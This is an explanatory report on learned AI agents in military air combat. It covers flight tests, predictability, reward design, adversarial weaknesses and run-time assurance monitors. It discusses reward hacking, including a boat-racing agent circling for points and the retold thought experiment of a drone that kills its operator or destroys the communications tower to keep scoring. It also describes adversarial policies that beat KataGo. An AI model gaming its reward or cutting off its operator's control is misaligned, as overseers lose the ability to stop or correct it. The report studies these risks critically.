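Helsing's agent Centaur flew on a Gripen, a standard fighter type rather than an experimental aircraft. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights, beginning on 28 May 2025. On the third, on 3 June, Centaur fought beyond visual range against a crewed Gripen D. It controlled its aircraft's manoeuvres and cued its pilot to fire simulated missiles.

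Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors, which the X-62A's agents could not do in 2023. An airborne early-warning aircraft gave both sides additional targeting data. Saab varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some engagements switched off the command-and-control data to see how the agent performed without it.

Helsing says that the integration on the Gripen proves that its agents can handle the "real-world dynamics of warfare", but its announcement gives no number of engagements, wins or losses to support this broad claim. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a pilot could beat an AI-supported opponent. His opinion is informed, but Saab is one of the companies behind the project.

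Saab and Helsing went from defining the scenario to the first flight in less than six months. Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, reported that Saab planned further flights for the rest of 2025 and was considering fights between two AI-enabled Gripens and two crewed aircraft, though only in simulation.

### Missile evasion and infrared intercepts

The X-62A's next widely reported tests had narrower aims. In Have Remy, agents tried to escape simulated surface-to-air missiles. Aerospace America reports that students at the Test Pilot School tested at least five agents over about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took control back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

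Much of what the agents did was familiar to the pilots, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. But once, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose outwards, which made the crew float in their seats before the aircraft dived. A fighter pilot who took part said some of the manoeuvres did not resemble traditional missile evasion. An unusual manoeuvre may be a good tactic that pilots have overlooked, or it may exploit a flaw in the simulated missile, and finding out which would require a real missile.

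Defense One (2026) reports that the onboard AI detected the missile and evaded it without the pilot's control. The missile existed only in software, so the AI was responding to a simulated warning and did not have to pick out a real missile among other signals.

Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" from more than 100 test points but publishes no measure of the gap between simulation and flight. It may have such figures, since its engineers also tested software that compares an agent's behaviour in the two. The participants wanted to find out whether an agent trained this way could move from simulator to aircraft, and they agreed that it had. They said the share of missiles evaded was not the point, since some scenarios offered no escape.

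In April 2026, the X-62A pursued a real target using its own sensor, which addressed the main weakness of the 2023 dogfights. The test, Have Heat, used an infrared pod that the Air Force already flies on crewed fighters. Kohler confirms in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the agent steered the aircraft from live sensor data. The X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights, with a T-38 jet trainer as the target, according to Lockheed Martin figures in TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*.

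The success rate can't be calculated from the total of 27 without the number of failed attempts. Intercepting a trainer is also easier than fighting an aircraft that tries to escape or shoot back. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A next, which would give future agents the distance measurements that an infrared sensor doesn't provide.

### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so the Air Force is converting six more F-16s under a programme called VENOM. Each receives a kit that lets software operate the flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the kit includes an automatic throttle so that an agent can control thrust as well as the control surfaces. The project's simulated fights began in 2024 with one aircraft on each side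 and later involved two.

The modified jets began flying in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked safely, and an agent controlled one of them in July, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). These flights tested the aircraft and equipment more than tactics, and neither AFRL nor DARPA announced how well the agent performed.

DARPA will now use the jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, where it plans to test several agents in live flight and then work towards combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

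The public tests have each made some parts of combat real while leaving others out.

| Test | Real aircraft as opponent or target | Agent used its own aircraft's sensors to locate it | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | No | No | No scores |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Yes | No, data link from the F-16 | No scores |
| Centaur, May and June 2025 | Yes | Yes, with outside help in some runs | No scores |
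| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | No | No, simulated warning | No evasion rate |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | 27 intercepts, no failure rate |
| VENOM, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | No performance results |

### What armed forces have fielded

None of these programmes has announced that a learned agent has entered operational service. Weapons with other kinds of AI are easier to find, and people can mistake them for evidence of learned tactics. A military drone could recognise targets with a neural network, as the Delft racer recognised gates, and still follow a written flight plan. The Delft policy itself had learned only to fly a known course quickly, which is much simpler than outmanoeuvring an enemy.

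In the United States, the most likely route into service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two types are the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Pre-production versions took part in an operational test in Nevada in July 2026. TWZ reports that the Air Force hopes to field the first by 2030, with people authorising lethal attacks.

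Have Heat is relevant to these aircraft because the Air Force wants them to carry infrared sensors ahead of crewed fighters. But TWZ's account does not describe how the drones' own software chooses manoeuvres. The software could use written rules, a learned policy or both, and successful flights alone would not show which.

Certification may also slow the change. In 2024, Valpiani said there was not yet a pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The Test Pilot School could fly its agents anyway because a safety pilot could disengage them, but an uncrewed combat aircraft has no one aboard to do that.

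Sweden has flown Centaur on the Gripen E, a fighter its air force is buying, but did so under a contract to study future fighters. TWZ's 2025 report describes operational use on Swedish Gripens as a possibility. Even if Centaur doesn't enter service, the results will still inform Sweden's choice of its next combat aircraft, which it plans to decide by 2031.

Public evidence from China is thinner. Sun's simulator for combat beyond visual range lists affiliations with the Air Force Engineering University, a military institution, and a civilian university in Beijing. The simulator is open to other researchers and models American aircraft, including the F-16 and F-22. It is evidence that China is researching learned air combat, but not that it has built a weapon. In May 2024, Fortune reported in an article on an American test programme that there was "no indication" that China had found a way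 to test such agents outside a simulator. That assessment is now more than two years old. The Chinese military has little reason to publish such tests, so their absence from open sources is weak evidence that they have not happened.

Drones in Ukraine are in combat, but the label "AI drone" rarely identifies the software that chooses their actions. With terminal guidance, one well-known function, an operator marks a target in the video image, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. This requires software that tracks the target from one image to the next and a rule for steering towards it, but not a policy trained in simulated battles.

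A learned flight policy would fit on such a drone. The Delft policy ran on the flight controller of an aircraft weighing less than a kilogram, and Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that its speed suggests military uses. But it relied on a map of the course and gates of known size, neither of which would be available on a battlefield. An investigator cannot tell from footage of a drone hitting a vehicle whether a person, a written steering rule or a learned policy controlled its final turn. The investigator would need the developer's account of how the software was trained, or the software itself.

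## Predictability: what can be known in advance about a learned policy

Officers who call a weapon predictable may mean that it always responds to the same situation in the same way, that someone can explain what it did, that its failure rate is known, or that its operator can tell what it will do next. A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. For example, people know how often a tossed coin lands heads but can't predict the next toss.

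| Property | Question | Scripted agent | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes, unless the rules include random choices | Yes, if it is frozen, makes no random choices and runs on the same hardware |
| Traceability | Can a person trace why it acted? | Usually | Rarely, beyond the general aim of the reward |
| Known rates | How often does each kind of outcome occur? | Only after enough realistic trials | Only after enough realistic trials |
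| Anticipation | Can the operator tell what it will do next? | Often, but so can an enemy who knows the rules | Sometimes its general aim, seldom the exact manoeuvre |

Scripted agents are clearly better than learned policies only in traceability. A frozen policy that always takes its most probable action is more repeatable than the scripted agent in Atlatl, which picks targets at random. A policy tested in thousands of recorded fights may also have a better-known failure rate than Aegis rules that a crew wrote last month.

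### Repeatability and rounding errors

A frozen neural network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, even though its calculation is just a long series of multiplications and additions. Pope and colleagues ran identical PHANG-MAN networks on identical inputs in identical software, but on a different type of graphics processor, the chip that does the network's calculations. The outputs differed by about one millionth, which was enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win in some simulated fights.

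The engineers suspected that the processors round numbers differently, but they did not confirm it. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but a network with 12,288 neurons has many numbers to add.

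These errors can compound, because each control setting moves the aircraft slightly, which changes the next observation, and the network responds to that change. Without this feedback, the errors would hardly matter. PHANG-MAN sets its controls 50 times a second, or 15,000 times in a full five-minute fight, and 15,000 errors of a millionth add up to just 0.015. If feedback made the difference between two fights grow by 5 per cent at every step, it would be 11 times as large after one second and a million times as large in less than six. At 1 per cent per step, a millionfold increase would take about 28 seconds. These growth rates are invented, and the real ones would vary during a fight.

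Small differences matter most near a boundary. An opponent takes damage only inside the 2-degree firing cone, so a slight change in angle at the cone's edge can determine whether it takes any. PHANG-MAN's selector picks the lower-level policy with the highest score, so a tiny error can change its choice when two policies score almost the same.

To remedy this, Lockheed Martin's engineers trained the policies with shortened numbers, cutting the values that describe the state to six decimals and the control values to two. Outputs of 0.437218 and 0.437219 then both become 0.43, and the two aircraft move identically. This did not visibly weaken the agent. In test fights, the two versions with all values shortened did slightly better than a similar version without the change.

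Cutting decimals cannot remove every difference, though. Outputs of 0.439999 and 0.440000 become 0.43 and 0.44, a gap 10,000 times larger. If the two processors' outputs always differed by a millionth, about one pair in 10,000 would fall on opposite sides of such a boundary. With four controls, each set 50 times a second, that would happen about once every 50 seconds. Pope and colleagues do not report how often fights still turned out differently on the two processors. An air force that replaces the computer in an aircraft may therefore have to repeat some of its tests, even if the policy is unchanged.

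Scripted weapons have rounding errors too. According to the General Accounting Office's 1992 report, a rounding error caused the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991. The system counted time in tenths of a second, a value its computer could not store exactly. After about 100 hours of continuous operation, its clock calculation was off by a third of a second, so it searched for the incoming missile in the wrong place.

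### Tracing an action to a reason

When the practice opponent that DeMay and colleagues built brakes suddenly, a programmer can trace the braking to a written rule. When PHANG-MAN brakes, an engineer can print every number it calculated beforehand, but a pilot or an accident investigator could not use thousands of numbers as an explanation. Researchers have developed methods meant to provide explanations that people can use.

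In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that flew a simulated fighter in a two-dimensional game. The agent could hold its course, turn left, turn right, accelerate, decelerate or shoot. Using 1,000 test runs, the researchers compared the average reward for each action the agent chose with what the other actions would have earned. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than the alternatives would have. Decelerating earned little because a slow aircraft was easy to hit, and the agent rarely did it.

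Such a comparison can help a developer notice that an agent is using an action in the wrong circumstances. But a developer cannot tell from an average over 1,000 runs why the aircraft turned left at a particular moment. The agent's chosen actions also earned more reward, as expected, because it was trained to choose actions that do. The researchers did not test whether seeing the charts helped people predict the agent's behaviour. The method would be harder to use on PHANG-MAN, whose four controls allow at least 100 million combinations even when values are rounded to two decimal places, assuming each control covers a range of 1.

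*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) presents a method for following an agent during training. The researchers tested it on agents that attack computer networks, but they expect it to work for other kinds of agent. The method records how the agent's estimates of the value of its actions change, when its prediction errors suddenly jump and how much it is still exploring. These signals show developers when a strategy emerges, settles or collapses. Developers could then look at the agent's experiences from that period and perhaps find what led to a bad habit. Because the method tracks training, it would not help an operator during a fight.

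Both methods are mainly useful to developers. Neither gives a commander a reliable reason for a single manoeuvre.

### What the reward function can and cannot predict

People can read a learned system's reward function and see what training will encourage, but it may not be obvious how an agent could earn the reward. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The simulated combat squad that collected points for moving towards the enemy had a similar problem.

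A careful reader of the reward formula can sometimes find such a loophole before training. In Kar and colleagues' formula, an aircraft that circles inside the target zone with the enemy in view earns 2 points per step for its position and 1 for seeing the enemy, and loses 0.1 for the time it takes, a net gain of 2.9. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, circling indefinitely is worth about 290 points. Hitting the target is worth only 200 and ends the run. A run that lasts 2,000 steps counts as a failure and loses 1,000 points, but discounting over that many steps reduces the penalty to almost nothing.

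The trained agent completed its task in 825 of 1,000 test runs, so it did not generally exploit this loophole. This may be because circling near an armed enemy is dangerous, and the agent lost 500 points if it was hit. Someone reading the formula could suspect the problem, but would have to test the agent to find out what it had learned.

The best-known military example is a scenario that the US Air Force says it never simulated. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the service, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

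Suppose, as a thought experiment, that a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and its operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator and destroys every site earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second total to 50, so obeying scores higher. But the drone can still earn 100 points by destroying the communications tower, which carries no penalty. The designers could penalise that as well, but they would have to think of every other way the drone could block the operator's orders.

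Rewarding only the attacks that the operator has approved would be better, because a drone that cut the link would then receive no more approvals and no more points. But the drone could still earn more by making forbidden targets look like permitted ones.

The story could happen only if the simulator let the drone attack its own side, the software allowed a strike when the operator had not replied, and the drone tried the attack often enough in training to learn from it. Designers can prevent all three. The story is therefore poor evidence that a real drone would attack its operator, but it illustrates why adding one penalty after another is a weak way to control an agent.

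### How many trials are enough

If nobody can read a policy, testers have to estimate how often it fails from trials. A clean record leaves more doubt than it may seem to. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
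p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well unless n is small.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Even if the X-62A never failed an attempt during its 27 infrared intercepts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. To lower that upper bound to 0.1 per cent, the Air Force would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take nearly 900 flights at the same pace of 27 intercepts in eight flights. One failure in those 3,000 attempts would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

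PHANG-MAN's test results show how easy it is to infer too much from a clean record. The version that Lockheed Martin submitted to the AlphaDogfight final never lost by flying too low in 300 test fights, but its true rate of such losses could still have been as high as 1 per cent. An almost identical version with one day less training lost three of 300 fights this way, which is also 1 per cent. The extra day may have made the agent safer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The engineers had also chosen the submitted version from 13 candidates because it had the best overall results, and the best results among many candidates are usually partly due to luck.

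The count of tests starts again whenever developers retrain the policy, because a new version may fail in new places. This is a problem for programmes that update their agents within hours. Developers can reuse old results if they have good reason to think the change was harmless, but it is hard to be sure with a neural network.

The formula applies equally to scripted agents, though an analyst can sometimes assess them without trials. For a rule like the one for anti-radiation missiles, the analyst can work out the response to every possible track. But someone still has to estimate how often friendly aircraft will produce tracks that trigger a dangerous response, a step the Patriot's designers got wrong before 2003.

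### Why more simulation does not settle the matter

A developer who cannot afford 900 flights can run billions of simulated fights instead. Three billion without a failure would put the upper bound at one in a billion, but only for fights in that simulator. The failure rate in the real world also depends on how often the simulator is wrong:

```
real failure rate = (1 − m) × s + m × q
```

Here m is the share of real fights in which the simulator leaves out or misrepresents something important. The policy fails at rate s in the fights that the simulator gets right and at rate q in the others. Suppose the simulator omits a sensor fault that occurs in 2 per cent of real fights, and the policy fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 1 per cent. More simulated fights give a better estimate of s but do not change m or q. The Delft team's faster racing policy, M17, had this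 problem and crashed more often in real flight than in simulation.

Developers can reduce m by improving the simulator, but they need real flights to learn how large it still is. To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of fights contain an important surprise, they again need about 3,000 real fights without one, by the 3/n rule. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a policy crashes once in a million simulated fights, engineers can study that crash and use a flight test to recreate conditions they might never have thought of otherwise.

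### Weaknesses that an enemy can look for

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the weapon will be used, but an enemy will try to create situations that differ from the trials. The best evidence of what weaknesses a determined opponent can find in a learned policy comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Researchers can test strong Go programs at little expense and as often as they like.

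KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, reached a superhuman level through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy solely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The policy won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays poorly enough for amateurs to beat it.

The attack leads KataGo to build a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, and then surrounds that group. KataGo has many chances to save it but, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, continues to rate its position as winning long after it has lost. The site also cites KataGo's creator, David Wu, who suggested that this happens because such programs have trouble judging looped groups, which are normally very rare. If these groups hardly ever appeared in training,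 KataGo had little opportunity to learn about them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-made positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which concentrates on local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. Each defended program then faced adversaries trained to beat it. The table gives the results and the number of positions the program examined before each move, since more searching usually makes it harder to beat.

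| Defence | Success of the original attack | Success of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | None | 91% at 512 positions per move; 56% against a later version at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rare | 81% at 512 positions per move; 42% for another adversary at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 positions per move | 78% at 65,536 |

Searching more positions helped in some cases. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games against the second defence won only 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But another adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program, still won 42 per cent when the program examined 65,536. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the loop. People could hardly tell these versions apart and found them no harder to defend against, but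 the program's defence against one version did not work against the next.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, did better with a network that combines both designs. It reduced the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent, but they measured this on 24 existing games played by the original adversary. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks, but failed when someone trained a new one.

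Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives the program little reason to explore unusual positions. Heron's league of 102 varied opponents may have protected its agent better than simple self-play would have, but nobody has published results from a similar attack on that agent.

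An enemy air force would have more trouble finding a learned policy's weaknesses than the Go researchers had. The researchers could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they wanted and run its network on any position. An enemy would need a captured aircraft, stolen software or a good imitation. A real aircraft also cannot be positioned as freely as a stone on a board, so some weaknesses might exist only in positions that an opponent could never reach.

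But an enemy might not need an exact copy. The original attack also worked against Go programs it had never trained on, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer. If one pilot found a manoeuvre that confused a learned policy, other pilots could use it too, and it would probably work against every aircraft with the same software.

In a smaller example from simulated air combat, *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent that trained against a scripted opponent and learned to exploit the opponent's protection against flying too low. The researchers then tested it from 400 random starting situations against eight versions of the script, with different rules switched on or off. The agent had positive results against all eight but performed much worse against some. Its wins depended partly on the weakness it had found in the script's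 rules.

### Surprising the enemy but not one's own side

Unpredictability can be an advantage in war. A pilot who always breaks left is easy to shoot down, and reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it can produce tactics the enemy has not seen. A force wants to predict how its own weapons will behave while keeping the enemy from doing so. This is possible if the force has information the enemy lacks, or if the two sides need to predict different things.

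Random choices can make a policy predictable to friendly forces but not to the enemy. Suppose a defending aircraft breaks left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. An attacker who knows this can prepare for a left turn and be right four times out of five. If the aircraft instead chooses each direction half the time, even an attacker who knows the whole policy can only guess. The aircraft makes its choice using a sequence of computer-generated numbers, so a friendly aircraft with the same secret sequence and the same view of the fight could know the next turn in advance.

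A commander mainly needs to know where an aircraft may fly and what it may attack, so friendly forces may not need to predict its next turn. An enemy gunner needs to know where it will be in two seconds. A policy could therefore vary its turns freely within an area known to its own side, provided something enforces the boundary, such as a separate monitor that overrides the policy (run-time assurance).

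A wingman flying close by needs more detail. Designers can help by giving the agent a small number of recognisable aims. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system with only three types of low-level policy, which the researchers kept simple because few, simple policies suit real engagements. The "engage" policy tries to get behind the enemy and point at it. Part of its reward depends on an angle, falling from 1 at zero degrees to 0.37 at 10 degrees and 0.02 at 20. If a display showed that "engage" was active, a pilot would know roughly where the aircraft was trying to go, though not which way it would turn to get there. The display would be less useful if the active policy kept changing. PHANG-MAN's selector can switch policies ten times a second, much faster than a pilot could follow.

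Researchers can test whether pilots can anticipate an agent. DARPA's dogfighting programme measured something related when pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa with sensors that recorded their physical reactions, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. But a pilot may trust an agent without being able to guess its next move, or guess the move correctly and dislike it. A more direct test would be to pause a simulated fight, ask the pilot where the agent will be in two seconds and compare the answer with where the agent actually goes.

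A novel manoeuvre is useful to a force that has seen it in tests and knows when it works. If the agent first uses it in combat, the wingman has no more warning than the enemy, so the surprise is no advantage. KataGo's developers likewise could not have planned around its weakness, because they did not know about it until someone attacked it.

The arrangement also depends on secrecy. If the enemy captures an intact drone, it can run the policy as often as the owner can and train an adversary against it. If the owner then changes the secret sequence behind the random choices, the enemy still cannot predict the next turn, but it may find a weakness that exists whichever way the drone turns.

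## Putting written limits around a learned policy

Tests cannot rule out every failure of a learned policy, so engineers also put written limits around it. In run-time assurance, a separate program checks what the policy is about to do and overrides it if the action would break a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The technique is older than learned air combat, and one of its best-known successes involved a human pilot.

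In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which did not need to identify the cause of the dive, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a design that could also supervise a neural network.

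### From proposal to override and back

Suppose a learned policy is flying an F-16 that must stay above 10,000 feet. The aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, so it loses 400 feet of altitude every second. The backup is the manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses on the F-16, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. If the roll takes one second, the pull-out distance is:

```
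height lost in the roll    = 400 × 1                      = 400 feet
radius of the pull-up, R   = 800² / ((5 − 1) × 32.2)      ≈ 4,970 feet
height lost in the pull-up = R × (1 − cos 30°)            ≈ 670 feet
pull-out distance          = 400 + 670                    = 1,070 feet
```

The 32.2 is the acceleration of gravity in feet per second squared. The formula subtracts 1 from the 5 g because 1 g of the pull only holds the aircraft up. The formula assumes a constant speed.

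The monitor checks ten times a second, and the engineers have added a buffer of 200 feet, so the backup must level the aircraft out no lower than 10,200 feet. At 11,400 feet, the policy issues a command to continue the dive. The next step would take the aircraft to 11,360 feet, where the backup could still level it out at 10,290, so the monitor lets the command through. At 11,280 feet, after one more step the backup could only level it out at 10,170, so the monitor blocks the policy's command and starts the backup. The aircraft levels out at about 10,210 feet, and the monitor returns control to the policy.

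Checking only the current altitude would catch the danger too late. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-out takes about 3,200 feet. An aircraft at 12,500 feet would be well above the limit, but this manoeuvre could no longer keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

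Designers also have to choose when the monitor returns control to the policy. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes unlatched systems, which can switch back and forth frequently, from latched ones, which keep control until the aircraft meets a separate condition. If a policy still favours diving, an unlatched monitor may have to interrupt it repeatedly. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) shows the same behaviour in a simulated dive from 1,000 metres. The system waited about four seconds, rolled and pulled up as hard as its limits allowed, and stopped once the aircraft had recovered.

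The same division of labour works outside aviation. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned policy chooses both a control command and how long to wait before the next one. If a one-step-ahead prediction exceeds a threshold, a simple backup controller takes over and the waiting time drops to its minimum. The researchers set the threshold low enough that the backup still has the force to recover. Reinforcement learning then optimises performance inside that boundary, without having to guarantee safety.

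### How late a monitor can wait

A monitor that intervenes early is safer but gets in the way. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. In the example above, the backup starts with about half a second to spare.

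The developers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example. Pilots can turn it off, and one told researchers that pilots probably would after a single unnecessary pull-up. A learned policy can't switch off its monitor, but needless interventions could still make it lose a fight.

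One alternative to a sudden switch is to blend the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. The backup's share of control, λ, rises as the aircraft gets closer to a limit:

```
λ = e^(−βh)
command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command
```

Here h is the margin the backup manoeuvre would leave, and β sets how abruptly the system steps in. If β were 0.005 per foot, the backup would have less than 1 per cent of the control with 1,000 feet to spare, 37 per cent with 200 feet and full control with no margin. If the pilot commanded 0.5 g and the backup commanded 2 g, the aircraft would receive about 1.05 g with 200 feet to spare.

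Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a boundary on the map). The aircraft stayed within all three, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. Near the altitude limits, it bounced gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup, and at the floor the system intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails had no limit to prevent.

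These flights are good evidence that such a filter can work on a fighter, but none of them used a learned policy, which might push the aircraft toward a limit in ways a test pilot would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

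### Penalties, masks and proofs

Developers can also try to build the limit into the policy, most simply by subtracting reward for violations. Suppose crossing the altitude floor loses the agent 100 points, and a low attack earns 10 extra points but has a 5 per cent chance of crossing it. The expected penalty is 5 points, so training favours the attack. A penalty of 1,000 would discourage the attack, but it might also make the agent avoid low altitudes where it could have fought safely. PHANG-MAN's developers penalised low flight, and one late version still lost three of 300 test fights by flying too low.

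Action masking removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. If a policy gives a left turn a probability of 0.5, level flight 0.3 and a dive 0.2, masking the dive leaves 0.625 for the turn and 0.375 for level flight. Masking is easy in a wargame with a list of legal moves. With continuous controls, whether a stick movement is dangerous depends on the aircraft's speed, height and attitude, so the mask needs a prediction like the one in run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often call run-time assurance a "shield" when they use it during training. A shield prevents simulated crashes, but an agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad dive may depend on the shield in flight.

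Formal verification tries to prove properties of the network itself. If an artificial neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero when that is negative, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, we can prove without testing any cases that its output never exceeds 2. In a whole network, each such neuron can be either active or at zero, so the 192 neurons of a network the size of the Delft racing policy could have up to 2^192 combinations, a number with 58 digits. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network. A bound on one output also doesn't show where the aircraft will be after a thousand outputs. To show that, the proof has to include the flight model. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that neural controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

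| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing, though violations usually become rarer | A realistic simulator and a well-chosen penalty | A large penalty can make the agent too cautious |
| Action masking | The policy never takes an action on the forbidden list | The list is right for every situation | The agent loses useful actions if the list is too broad |
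| Shielding or run-time assurance | The aircraft stays within the stated limits | Correct sensors and model, enough time and a backup that works | Buffers and interventions restrict tactics |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a stated range | The right property and range, and an accurate flight model if the proof covers motion | The developer may have to use a smaller network |

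### How the X-62A's agents came to follow the rules

DARPA's early dogfighting agents had few written limits. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines, combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, which restrict where weapons may be used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also lacked rules against overloading the airframe. The developers added these before the dogfights with a real opponent.

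The team used several layers of protection. In *The AI Test Force*, Valpiani, the test school's commandant, told Prince that testers checked, first in simulation and then in flight, whether agents followed the rules for human pilots. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran the simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials, built the software that connects the agents to the aircraft. APL put the training rules and safety protocols into that software and monitored them there before flights.

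The aircraft had its own "safety trips", which engineers had proved in the late 1990s with other experimental controls. The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting", because the situation still seems to be getting worse at first. The team left this system unchanged for the agents. An official on the Air Force laboratory's programme told AFRL that the trips were key to updating the agents quickly between flights.

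AFRL says the agents stayed within real airspace boundaries during the December 2022 flights. It does not say whether they had learned to do so or whether other software held them back. For fights against a crewed F-16, Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions for stopping a practice fight. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

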